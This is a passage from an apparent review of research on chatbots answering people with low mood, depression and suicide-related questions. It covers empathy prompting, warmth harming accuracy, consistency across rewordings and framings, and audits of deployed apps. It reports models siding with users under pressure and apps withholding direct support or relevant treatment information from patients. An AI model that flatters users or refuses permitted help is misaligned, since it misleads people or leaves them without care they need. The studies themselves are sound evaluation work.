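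The counsellors did much better than any of the models, unlike in most blinded comparisons. These volunteers were reading long dialogues, where a short, pointed question can be more useful than a complete answer. ChatGPT usually gave long solutions and asked few probing questions. GPT-4, acting as an automated judge, still gave ChatGPT higher average empathy scores than PsyMix. The volunteers rated the counsellors 0.46 points higher than PsyMix, but the paper's abstract describes PsyMix's empathy as comparable to that of human counsellors because GPT-4 gave the two similar scores.

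In *Empathy-R1*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason in four steps. The model identifies the person's emotions and situation, then the causes and beliefs behind them, then what the person wants from the exchange, and finally chooses a strategy for replying. They first trained it on 200 examples that a psychology professional had checked, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

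Twenty members of the public ranked replies from six systems to 100 requests for help. They put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the original Qwen3 model. On questions from an older data set, its lead over the nearest rival was smaller, at 37.5% to 28.0%. These rankings reflect the combined effect of data, training and reasoning. The researchers used only automatic text metrics to measure the effect of removing the four reasoning steps. With the reasoning, a BLEU score that counts only single words rose from 0.296 to 0.314, but a metric based on longer matching sequences fell from 0.054 to 0.045.

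People compared the original Qwen3 model with its built-in reasoning on and off. They ranked it first 11.4% of the time with reasoning and 16.3% without. On the older data set, the figures were almost equal (9.5% and 10.3%). General-purpose reasoning therefore did not improve perceived empathy in these comparisons, although reasoning designed around therapy might.

*The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) separated the effects of reasoning from those of training more cleanly. The study concerned acceptance and commitment therapy, which aims to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than remove them. Tahir trained a small Llama model with three billion parameters on 50 invented therapy transcripts in two ways, by imitation and by preference training, which teaches a model to favour better replies over worse ones. Each kind of trained model and the untrained original held 150 simulated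 sessions of 25 turns with reasoning and 150 without, and an automated judge scored the whole sessions.

| Model | Empathy without reasoning | Empathy with reasoning | Fidelity to the therapy without reasoning | Fidelity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.45 | 5.29 | 26.26 | 26.87 |
| Trained by imitation | 4.72 | 5.07 | 22.12 | 24.79 |
| Preference-trained | 5.76 | 5.68 | 29.48 | 29.56 |

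Reasoning significantly helped only the models trained by imitation, but they still scored below the original model. It made no significant difference to either score for the preference-trained models, which were the best. It also had no significant effect on the original model, where the reasoning came from a prompt alone.

Both the simulated patient and the judge were language models, so no human assessed these sessions. Tahir had adapted the judge from Mistral-Large using human-rated transcripts. Mistral-Large had also written the training transcripts, so the judge may have given higher scores to models that picked up Mistral-Large's style. However, the models trained to directly imitate those transcripts scored lowest. The judge's empathy scores also correlated at 0.84 to 0.87 with three of the fidelity scales, so they may largely reflect one overall impression of each session.

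### Guidance and the pull of validation

A model that knows a therapy well might need only a good prompt to apply it. Napiwotzki and colleagues' training material had raised models' adherence to behavioural activation without changing their empathy scores. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026) examined whether such guidance changes which therapeutic move a model makes. They tested Gemma 3, Mistral and GPT-OSS, three open models that had scored 75% to 90% on exam questions about cognitive behavioural therapy.

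The researchers gave each model a breakdown of the user's situation, thoughts, emotions and behaviour, along with related clinical terms. At each turn, the model drafted three replies. One offered validation, one asked questions to help the user examine a belief (Socratic questioning), and one suggested another way of seeing the situation. The model scored its drafts and sent the one with the highest score.

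In one conversation, a user who claimed to make no errors at work couldn't see how they might be wrong about their colleagues. Without the guidance, Gemma praised the user's confidence and suggested they might have blind spots. With it, Gemma asked whether they remembered any feedback that suggested they could improve.

To measure such changes, Sinha and colleagues converted the texts to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the distances between them. Their measure is:

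F = wΔ² / (d + ε)

Here w is the weight of the chosen strategy, and Δ is the difference between the guided and unguided replies' distances from the user's message. d is the distance between the guided reply and the model's typical unguided reply, and ε is how much that typical reply moves when someone rewords the basic prompt.

F averaged between 1.18% and 1.34%, which the researchers take as a sign that guidance affects the models only slightly. These percentages don't measure how many replies changed or how much they improved. F is calculated by squaring Δ, which makes a small distance much smaller. If w is 0.8, Δ is 0.1, d is 0.35 and ε is 0.05, F is only 2%, and doubling Δ raises it to 8%. A reply also gets the same score whether it moves towards the user's wording or away from it.

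The models' choices are easier to interpret. Each model produced 140 guided replies to simulated users. Eight reviewers, most with a background in psychology, read one conversation per model and rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how strongly each strategy appeared.

| Model | Chose validation | Chose Socratic questioning | Reviewers saw strong validation | Reviewers saw strong questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
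| Gemma 3 | 21.4% | 77.9% | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral | 64.3% | 25.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 82.1% | 17.9% | 46.3% | 61.3% |

The paper's abstract reports that all three models remained biased towards validation. This was clearly true of Mistral. Gemma chose questions in more than three-quarters of its turns, but reviewers still saw more validation than questioning in its replies, perhaps because many of its questions followed a sympathetic opening. GPT-OSS showed the reverse pattern. A model's own label for a reply is therefore a poor guide to its content, a problem that Chain of Empathy shares. Mistral offered another way of seeing the situation in 10% of turns, and the other two models rarely or never did.

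In preliminary tests with GPT-5.1 as an automated judge, the share of these models' replies rated effective was 6 to 7 percentage points higher with the guidance than without it. The human reviewers scored only guided replies, so they could not judge whether the guidance improved them. The reviewers also barely agreed on which of the three drafts was best (kappa between 0.02 and 0.12).

Sinha and colleagues also compared the simulated sessions with the role-plays by human therapists on which they were based. In both, the client's language became more positive over time. It also became calmer in the human sessions, but slightly more agitated in the simulated ones. The therapist model is only one possible cause of this difference, because the simulated sessions were shorter (ten turns, compared with about 60) and a model also wrote the simulated client's words.

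### What extra warmth costs

A prompt that makes a model warmer may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argued that training models to be warm has this effect. According to Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, that study trained models on 1,617 conversations rewritten in a warmer tone and found that they became less truthful and more inclined to agree with users. Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth was the cause, arguing that any further training can make a model forget things, whatever the tone of the training data.

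The researchers first tested prompts, which require no training. They ran GPT-4o-mini and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 sets of tests, using prompts with four levels of warmth that ranged from direct answers without emotional language to a strong emphasis on emotional connection. They also tried the prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues had used to make every answer warm.

As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics problems fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. With Ibrahim and colleagues' prompt, its score on factual questions fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt raised Llama's mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, but halved its medical reasoning score from 43.4% to 21.7%. The prompt's detailed instructions may have led Llama to reason more, which would explain the gain in mathematics. Both models' answers to counselling questions scored higher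 with warmer prompts.

These results don't fit the paper's title well. Forgetting cannot explain GPT-4o-mini's losses, because a prompt does not alter what a model has learned. The prompts differ in more than warmth, as Llama's large gain in mathematics suggests, but the steady decline across four levels is hard to explain without warmth.

The training experiments are better evidence for Shi and colleagues' claim. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations in the original wording, then trained fresh copies of the models on warm rewrites of the same conversations. The table shows two of the results. An automated judge scored empathy.

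| Model | Factual questions: original | After neutral training | After warm training | Empathy: original | After neutral training | After warm training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66% | 64% | 60% | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 | 54% | 49% | 45% | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 35% | 44% | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Neutral training alone caused much of the decline in test scores. On the four tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used, the warm version scored below the neutral one in only 4 of 12 comparisons, and never by more than four percentage points. Warm training raised empathy by about one point compared with neutral training.

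Shi and colleagues showed that warmth was not the only cause of the earlier losses, but their second experiment suggests that being warm about everything still does some harm. They wrote new training answers to 4,803 messages that resembled the tests more closely. In one set every answer was warm, while in the other the tone suited the subject, for example direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. The varied tone lowered two models' scores by 6 and 8 points and raised the third's by 20. Both sets answered the same messages, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the difference, although the test has only 125 items.

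The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. When GPT-4o-mini was told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts, its mathematics score stayed within 1.1 points of the baseline, and it did better on factual questions than under any other prompt. But messages about depression often involve both emotions and facts. Someone who writes, "I feel hopeless, is it too late for the tablets to work?" needs comfort and an accurate answer in the same reply. None of the prompts eliminated the models' tendency to side with the user, which remained at 89.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 77.2% for Llama even under the best prompt.

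### Whether people noticed

Only three of these experiments had people rate the empathy, or a similar quality, of versions that differed mainly in their therapeutic instructions or analyses.

| Study | Who judged | Comparison | Difference | Share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, psychiatrist chatbot | 14 users | With and without empathy instructions | 0.36 | 12% |
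| Wang and colleagues | 28 users | Highest-rated and lowest-rated version | 0.42 | 7% |
| Chen and colleagues, PsyMix | 16 readers | Trained with and without therapists' analyses | 0.31 | 8% |

The difference in the first row totals five points across 14 people, so it would disappear if five of them had scored the full prompt one point lower. The difference in the second row is a standardized mean difference of about 0.31, but picking the best and worst of four versions after the fact probably exaggerates it. With 28 people, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is about 0.55 or more, assuming that each person's two ratings correlate at 0.5. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 200 people. These studies therefore can't rule out a small benefit.

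Prompts are unlikely to make current chatbots seem much more empathetic, because the chatbots already write warmly without being told to. The caregivers gave even the lowest-rated version 80% of the possible points for empathy, and GPT-4 Turbo's ratings hardly changed when Lee, Suh and colleagues asked it for very high empathy. The models have more room to improve in what they do after the sympathetic opening. In the psychiatrist study, the empathy instructions lowered users' ratings of engagement by 0.71 points, twice as much as they changed the ratings of empathy.

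## Tests of whether similar messages get similar answers

Stability tests usually keep a model's instructions the same, unlike the prompting experiments, which changed them. Researchers can send the same user message again, reword it while keeping its meaning, or reframe it by putting the same concern in another context, such as a note about a patient.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, borrows two terms from the study of questionnaires. Test-retest reliability is consistency when researchers repeat a question, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across versions of the question that mean the same thing. Neither quite covers reframing, because a new context can change the best answer.

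### Measuring agreement

Pairwise agreement is the share of all possible pairs of replies that are of the same kind. If there are n replies and n_c of them belong to category c, it is:

A = Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose someone words "I can barely get out of bed" in ten different ways and gets seven supportive replies and three that only say to see a doctor. Ten replies make 45 pairs. The supportive replies form 21 matching pairs and the referrals form 3, so 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. That is not far above the minimum of 44%, which a five-five split would give, so seven out of ten is less consistent than it may sound.

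Some studies instead compare the reply to each rewording with the reply to the original message, or check whether any rewording changes the result. In this example, the first measure depends heavily on which reply the original message happened to get.

| Measure | Original got a supportive reply | Original got a bare referral |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement among the ten rewordings | 53% | 53% |
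| Rewordings with a different kind of reply from the original | 30% | 70% |
| At least one rewording changed the kind of reply | Yes | Yes |

None of these figures shows that the wording caused the answers to differ. If the original message, sent ten times, had also produced seven supportive replies and three referrals, chance alone could explain the result. A rewording test therefore needs either a comparison test that repeats the same message or a model with its randomness switched off.

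The result also depends on which replies count as similar. Two replies can share almost no words and still both acknowledge the feeling and ask how long it has lasted. Word overlap is a poor guide to meaning, as the BLEU example showed, so someone has to sort the replies by content. If the categories are very broad, such as "polite", almost any model would look stable.

### Sending the same message again

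Xiao and colleagues asked 30 of their questions about late-life depression a second time, and their consistency figures measure whether the two answers to each question agreed in clinical meaning. Two answers per question are enough to estimate average consistency across many questions, but they reveal little about consistency on any single question.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs of each message, or enough to estimate the average score to within 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If an empathy rating varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8, that precision would take about 62 runs, since (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.2)² is 61.5. The large studies of framing and wording described below sent each message either once or three times.

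The same guide advises researchers to use the interface for software developers (the API) rather than a chatbot's website. Most people use the website or app, where answers vary slightly more. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), repeated answers to general test questions matched 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chatbot interfaces. Mismatches were about two-thirds more common in the chatbot interfaces (5.2% against 3.1%).

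Answers in emotional-support conversations may vary more than answers to test questions, because a small difference early in a conversation can affect everything that follows. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, includes a case in which an automated judge gave ten re-runs scores from 3 to 9, three of them 5 or lower, so a single run could have made the chatbot look either good or bad.

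Lin says answers are nearly perfectly consistent at a temperature of zero, but *EMPATH* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro produced a different conversation every time even at zero, because the setting has no effect in its reasoning mode. Claude Opus 4.7 does not accept a temperature setting. Lin also warns that reliability results no longer apply once a company updates its model, which can happen without notice.

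### Rewording medical questions

Trivial changes of wording can greatly change a model's answers. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which GPT models reversed many of their preferences when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". Two 2026 studies looked for similar effects in medicine. Both used multiple-choice questions about diagnosis or medical knowledge, so neither tested emotional support.

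Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, started with 200 questions and had a model reword each in ten ways. To check that the meaning was preserved, they used models that assess whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewording only if it and the original each followed from the other. They did this instead of using similarity scores, which are unreliable here because they can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close. After further checks by automated judges and a clinician, 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings remained.

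The study tested 16 small open models, nine of which had extra medical training. On average, a model changed its answer for 7% to 17% of the rewordings, depending on the model and the set of questions. For 15% to 37% of the questions, a model was right with one wording and wrong with another. The extra medical training did not reliably help.

A low average rate of changed answers can come from a few very unstable questions. On the diagnosis questions, Llama 3.1 changed its answer for 7% of the rewordings. If each of the roughly nine rewordings per question had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, almost half of the questions would have had at least one change. The model switched between right and wrong on only 20% of the questions, so the changes probably clustered on those where its answers were already uncertain.

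Changing the form of the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language altered the models' answers most often, while spelling out abbreviations rarely did. Everyday language matters here because people rarely describe their own depression in clinical terms. The figures may be slightly too high for normal use because the researchers compressed the models to save memory. Without compression, Llama 3.1 changed its answer for only 3% of the reworded diagnosis questions.

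*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three older or medically trained models on 100 medical exam questions. GPT-3.5's rate of valid answers fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when synonyms replaced some medical terms, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure changed. Alkaeed calls such unpredictability unacceptable in healthcare, but these drops are modest.

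Some of the changes in answers may also have been justified, because the rewording may have altered the meaning. One listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". Alkaeed checked the rewordings with similarity scores and acknowledges that these can miss a negation or a change in disease stage. The study with the stricter check is therefore better evidence that wording alone can change an answer.

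### The same concern in six framings

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, studied replies to people in distress. They wrote 653 vague concerns, such as feeling emotionally unsettled and not knowing what to make of it, and left out crises and requests for a diagnosis. They presented each concern in a basic version and five other framings. Seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, answered each version with randomness switched off.

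The researchers sorted the replies into four categories. Weak or disengaged replies were evasive or generic. Restrained-supportive replies offered support without reading much into the message. Interpretive-supportive replies inferred feelings or circumstances the person had not mentioned, and escalated interpretations came close to a diagnosis. For the main analysis, the researchers compared restrained replies with the more interpretive ones. They don't explain how they counted the weak replies.

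They then used logistic regression to estimate how each framing changed the odds of an interpretive reply, compared with the basic version. The exponential of each coefficient gives an odds ratio:

odds ratio = exp(β)

For documentation, the odds ratio is exp(1.809), or about 6.1. This ratio applies to the odds of an interpretive reply, so it does not mean that such a reply is six times as likely. If 35% of replies to the basic version were interpretive, the odds would be 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. Multiplying by 6.1 gives odds of 3.3, which corresponds to 77% of replies, or a little over twice as many.

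| Framing | What changes in the published example | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The message becomes a note that begins "Patient reports" | 1.809 | 6.1 |
| Epistemic | The person has been trying to understand why they feel this way | 1.122 | 3.1 |
| Role | The person is seeking "psychologically informed guidance" | 1.019 | 2.8 |
| Liability | The person worries about their relationships or daily functioning | 0.776 | 2.2 |
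| Institutional | The message begins "In a mental health support setting" | 0.029 | 1.0 |

All the effects except the institutional one were statistically significant, but errors in the paper make their sizes uncertain. The main text puts the rate of interpretive replies under documentation framing at 0.63 for the larger Gemma model and 0.46 for the smallest Qwen model, while the appendix puts it at 0.96 for both. The main text's figures may be increases instead of rates, but they don't quite match the increases of 0.61 and 0.42 implied by the appendix.

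In one sentence of the results, the researchers also write that documentation framing produced lower rates of interpretation, although the coefficient beside it is positive. The rest of the paper and the appendix suggest higher rates, so "lower" is probably a mistake. A more serious problem is that the researchers barely describe who labelled the replies. A psychologist on the team reviewed some of the labels, but the researchers report no agreement figure.

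The framings also change the message's content, not just its context. The liability version adds a worry about daily functioning, which bears on whether someone is depressed, so a model that treated the message as more serious would be responding to new information. In the epistemic version the user comes close to asking for an explanation, and in the role version the user asks for psychological guidance, so an interpretive reply is reasonable for both. Most of these versions would probably fail Alkaeed and colleagues' test, which requires each message to follow from the other.

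Judging by the examples, the institutional framing adds the least about the person or what they want, and it had no measurable effect. The audit is therefore good evidence that these small models respond to added information and requests, but much weaker evidence that they treat equivalent messages differently. Rewording each concern without adding anything would have shown how much the replies change when only the wording does.

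Documentation framing is the hardest to judge. The example note mentions only mild distress, so it gives no more evidence of illness than the basic message does. A clinician may want more analysis than a patient would, but a near-diagnosis would be unjustified in either case.

Bedoui and colleagues also looked for traces of framing in the models' internal activity. They trained simple classifiers to predict a reply's category from this activity and tested them on a framing left out of the training. Balanced accuracy was 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 for guessing. However, they recorded the activity at the end of each reply, so the classifiers may have picked up what the model had just written. A classifier given only the words in the prompts scored higher, at 0.89 to 0.94, but they apparently did not test it on an unseen framing.

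In a further experiment, the researchers altered this activity while the models were writing. Moderate changes reduced interpretive replies in several models, particularly Mistral and one of the Qwen models, and added few disengaged ones. Stronger changes undid part of this reduction. The results suggest developers could reduce over-interpretation, but the test used only 50 prompts per model.

### Who is asking

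Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, ran a much larger test with current models. They wrote 19 case descriptions, including one of depression, each from the viewpoints of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. They paired each description with an open question about what the model would recommend and with four narrower questions about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. They sent every combination three times to each of 41 models from eight developers, which produced 35,055 replies.

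In the depression case, the clinician's note names moderate major depressive disorder and lists the symptoms in abbreviated form. The caregiver writes, "My wife has been really down for the past four months or so." The patient writes, "Ive been really depressed for like 4 months now", and leaves out apostrophes throughout. All three mention low energy, loss of enjoyment, poor concentration and trouble at work.

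Across all the cases, an automated judge found advice to consult a professional in 66% of replies to clinicians and 95% of replies to caregivers and patients. Disclaimers that the model was not a doctor, or not qualified to advise, appeared in 6% and 14% of these replies, respectively. The size of the difference depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 advised consulting a professional in 18% of replies to clinicians and 86% of replies to patients, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 93% and 94%.

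The judge probably overestimated how common this advice was. In a sample of 200 replies, it found the advice in 85%, while human coders found it in 74%. The coders agreed with one another on only 77% of the replies. Still, this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 29 percentage points.

Much of that gap looks sensible, since a clinician is already a professional. Differences in which treatments the models mentioned are harder to defend. The clearest example in the paper concerns lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder, and another concerns the antidepressant sertraline.

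| Result | Clinician | Caregiver | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies recommending lisdexamfetamine after an open question | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Replies recommending it after a question about medication | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| Average rating of the drug, from −3 to +3, by 20 models that never volunteered it to patients | +2.0 | +1.9 | +2.2 |
| Replies naming sertraline that used the brand name Zoloft | 17% | 29% | 35% |

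The ratings come from a separate test in which 29 of the models scored long lists of treatments. Twenty of them never mentioned lisdexamfetamine when patients asked an open question, but rated it just as suitable for patients as for clinicians' cases. Whether the models mentioned the drug therefore changed more than how they rated it. A patient who didn't know to ask about medication would usually not hear about the drug.

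This caution has some justification, because lisdexamfetamine is a stimulant that carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and a patient's own description may not distinguish binge eating from these conditions. When models did mention the drug to patients or caregivers, they also mentioned a prescriber in 191 of 265 cases and gave a dose in 4. Briefly mentioning the drug with a referral would inform patients without encouraging them to treat themselves.

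The comparison does not isolate the effect of who is asking, because the versions also differ in writing style and in how often they name the diagnosis. The clinician's version names it in all 17 cases that involve a disorder, the caregiver's in six and the patient's in seven. A patient who gave the formal diagnosis in tidy sentences might get an answer closer to the one the clinician gets. Flathers and colleagues also used the API without a system prompt, so replies in consumer apps may differ.

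The researchers sent each message three times, but the published results mostly combine the repeats. Three replies give only three pairs to compare. If there are two kinds of reply, either all three pairs match or only one does, so agreement for a single message can only be 100% or 33%. Repeats are therefore more useful when averaged over many messages. The researchers plan to release all the replies, which would let others separate differences due to chance from those due to the asker.

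### When an answer should change

Ferrario, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2024), in *The Role of Humanization and Robustness of Large Language Models*, argue that general tests of stability are not enough when a model responds to people with depression. They say the model should ignore accidental differences in wording, such as typing errors and synonyms, but should also recognise language typical of depression and respond as that language changes. They call this contextualized robustness. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it reports no experiment.

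These tests draw on research into how people with depression speak and write. On average, depressed people use more first-person pronouns, more modifying adverbs and simpler sentences. They focus more on themselves and return to the same worries. They also differ from healthy people in how they use the past tense and words about causes, achievement and death. When they speak, they pause more often and for longer, and their voices are slower, lower and more monotonous. A chatbot that receives only text cannot detect these features of speech.

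On social media, unstable use of words for negative emotions also predicts depression. These patterns can change as a person gets better or worse. Someone who used to write "work is getting me down" and now writes "I'm useless, I always was" has gone from blaming work to blaming themselves, and a model that treated the two messages as equivalent would miss that change.

A difficulty with this argument is that a feature such as short, simple sentences may come from depression, from typing on a phone or from writing in a second language. The patterns linked to depression are also averages over groups, and many people without depression use "I" a lot. A model that reacted strongly to these patterns could treat people differently because of their education or dialect. A change from someone's usual way of writing should be more informative than a single message, but a chatbot can only detect it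 with access to earlier conversations.

Even then, some of the change will be noise. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, 122 people described their mental state twice, two weeks apart, and language models estimated their depression scores from the words. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.66 to 0.77, compared with 0.85 to 0.87 for the same people's questionnaire scores. People's descriptions therefore seem to vary more than their symptoms do, so it is better to ask about a changed description than to conclude from it that the person's symptoms have changed.

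Ferrario and colleagues' distinction and Alkaeed and colleagues' test of meaning together give a workable rule. If two messages each imply the other, the substance of the answer should stay the same. If one message adds a fact about symptoms, safety or circumstances, the answer should change wherever that fact affects what the person needs. If only the person asking changes, the model can adapt its vocabulary and practical advice, but its assessment of the patient should stay the same. The table applies the rule to variations on "I can barely get out of bed."

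| New message | What it adds | Tailoring | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can barley get out of bed" | Nothing | None needed | The model no longer asks how long this has lasted |
| "I've barely got out of bed since spring" | Duration | The model suggests seeing a doctor | The model gives the same sleep tips as before |
| "I can barely get out of bed and nobody would notice" | Isolation, perhaps hopelessness | The model asks about support and safety | The model responds only to the tiredness |
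| "My husband can barely get out of bed" | A different asker | The model explains how to help him | The model treats the same signs as less serious |

In the second and third rows, the model fails if its answer stays the same. High agreement is therefore good only when the messages mean the same thing. A chatbot that sent everyone an identical paragraph of validation and advice would have a pairwise agreement of 100%, and models that follow the template found by Gueorguieva and colleagues may look stable partly for this reason. A good test would also include messages that should get different answers.

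*Curbside Chatbots* includes two cases in which treatment was probably unnecessary. When asked an open question, models recommended an average of 1.6 treatments or resources for ordinary stress and 5.0 for someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, compared with 11.8 across all 19 cases. The models adjusted their recommendations to the situation, but more than half of their replies to the bereaved person still recommended supportive therapy.

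### Perceived empathy across rewordings

None of these studies measured how empathic readers found the replies, and no study appears to examine how perceived empathy varies when depressed users word the same concern differently. The closest studies measure other outcomes. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) describes tests that vary the user, topic, context and tone of mental health questions, but it counts false statements and missing information in Llama 3.3's replies. *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts* (2026) restates a help-seeker's emotion in moderate and extreme forms to test whether a model's answers stay consistent. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) tests models on text with increasing amounts of noise, such as abbreviations.

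The blinded comparisons can't show whether similar messages get similar answers, because they typically used one wording of each message and one reply from each model. Their averages could be reliable even if individual replies were not. Suppose rewording a message changed the reply's empathy rating with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Over 101 posts, as in the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the average would typically shift by only 0.08 points (0.8/√101), too little to erase the models' lead over the human writers. But if the ratings were normally distributed, about one user in six would get a reply rated at least 0.8 points below the model's average for that concern, simply because of how they worded it.

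## Audits of deployed chatbots, from low mood to suicide risk

An audit of a deployed chatbot should test the whole product, but many studies described as audits test only the model, through its API. The difference matters a good deal when the messages are about suicide.

### Replies to low mood

In *Chatbots' Empathetic Conversations and Responses*, Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025) classified 6,850 real exchanges from 2016 to 2021 between people who felt low and SimSimi, a chatbot for casual conversation. Researchers rarely have access to such messages. SimSimi finds its replies by searching a database of more than 115 million stored messages and answers, rather than generating them as a language model does. Users help to fill the database by teaching SimSimi what to say, so a reply such as "Don't worry. I'm here" may be a line that another user once typed.

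In Chin and colleagues' study of the chatbot SimSimi, users simply expressed low feelings in three-quarters of the relevant messages and asked for ways to deal with depression in only 4.1%. Of SimSimi's relevant replies, 77.7% contained empathy, active listening or an open question, and 29.0% were coded as empathetic. These percentages exclude irrelevant replies, which were almost half of the total. Including them lowers the two figures to 39% and 15%.

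The researchers then chose 15 typical user messages and sent each one three times to seven other products.

| Product | Most common kind of relevant reply | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Solution, mostly search results | 88.2% |
| Google Assistant | Solution, mostly search results | 60.0% |
| Siri | Solution, mostly search results | 55.6% |
| ChatGPT | Solution, mostly suggestions for feeling better | 95.2% |
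| Wysa | Solution, often a link to its own programmes | 47.2% |
| Replika | Empathetic response | 50.0% |
| Woebot | Clarification question | 97.3% |

According to the paper's abstract, more than 75% of Replika's replies (28 of 36) were empathetic. That count equals the number of replies not coded as solutions, so it seems to include questions and active listening. The abstract also describes ChatGPT's answers as search results. According to the results section, those answers were more than 250 words long and opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry that you're feeling sad" before suggesting yoga, deep breathing, exercise and meditation. Each reply apparently got only one label, so the sympathetic openings weren't counted. Raters in the blinded comparisons would probably have given credit for them.

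The ChatGPT result is also dated, since the tests probably took place in 2023, when ChatGPT still introduced its advice with "As an AI language model". Woebot's result is limited because its typical question was whether it had correctly understood that the user was talking about loneliness. The answer helps the software choose its next step but doesn't establish how long someone has felt low or whether they are safe.

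### Questions graded by risk

Researchers began testing chatbots with more serious messages soon after ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, Thomas Heston had a simulated patient with worsening depression talk to 25 chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The chatbots typically didn't recommend human help until about halfway through the conversation, and few offered a crisis line.

In 2025, McBain and colleagues, who also ran the SIRI-2 tests, took a more systematic approach, using 30 suicide-related questions that included requests for support and questions about statistics, policy and suicide attempts. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of each question from 1 to 5, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The researchers then checked whether chatbots answered the low-risk questions and declined the high-risk ones. *AI chatbots and youth suicide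 risk*, a 2026 review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, concludes that chatbots generally do best when the risk is obviously low or high, and have more trouble in between.

Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, used the same 30 questions to compare chatbots' public web versions with API access. In March 2026, they sent each question 100 times to the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama, and 100 times to each model through an API with no system prompt. A classifier sorted the 30,000 replies into direct ones, which gave specific information or guidance on the question, and those that refused, deflected or gave a general safety message. The classifier agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample.

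The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often two replies from the same app to the same question fell into different groups.

| Risk level (number of questions) | Direct replies through the API | Direct replies in the app | Pairs of app replies that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low (4) | 100% | 99.1% | 2% |
| Low (5) | 100% | 98.0% | 2% |
| Medium (10) | 87.3% | 70.9% | 8% |
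| High (5) | 80.1% | 48.4% | 18% |
| Very high (6) | 24.8% | 4.6% | 4% |

The apps were least consistent on high-risk questions, one step below the top of the scale. In one of these questions, a person who had lost hope asked for the chatbot's opinion, which is closer to how a depressed user might write than a request for facts. Gemini's app answered it directly 52 times out of 100 and ChatGPT's 34 times, while the other three apps each did so 3 times. Two people who sent that message to Gemini would have had about an even chance of getting different kinds of reply. The wording was the same every time, so the variation came from the product alone.

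If someone says they have suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a clinician would want a direct reply that includes support and a crisis line. Grok's app gave no direct reply in 200 attempts at two such requests, although the model behind it always did through the API. Some of the app's replies may have contained a helpline number, because the researchers counted a bare redirection as indirect. Even so, users seem to have missed out on some support because of the same caution that is used to withhold dangerous facts.

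### What a test of only one version can miss

The chatbots answered very-high-risk questions directly far more often through the API (24.8%) than in the app (4.6%), but this difference didn't hold for every question or company. All the direct API replies came from three of the six questions. ChatGPT showed the opposite pattern, with direct replies to 5.8% of these questions in the app and 0.2% through the API. Across all 30 questions, Gemini was also slightly more direct in its app than through its API (76.7% against 71.0%).

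Cantor and colleagues attribute the overall gap largely to protections in the apps, such as system prompts and filters, but their experiment can't separate the effect of those protections from other differences, such as settings or web search. OpenAI and Meta do not publish the system prompts for their apps, which makes it harder for outsiders to find the cause.

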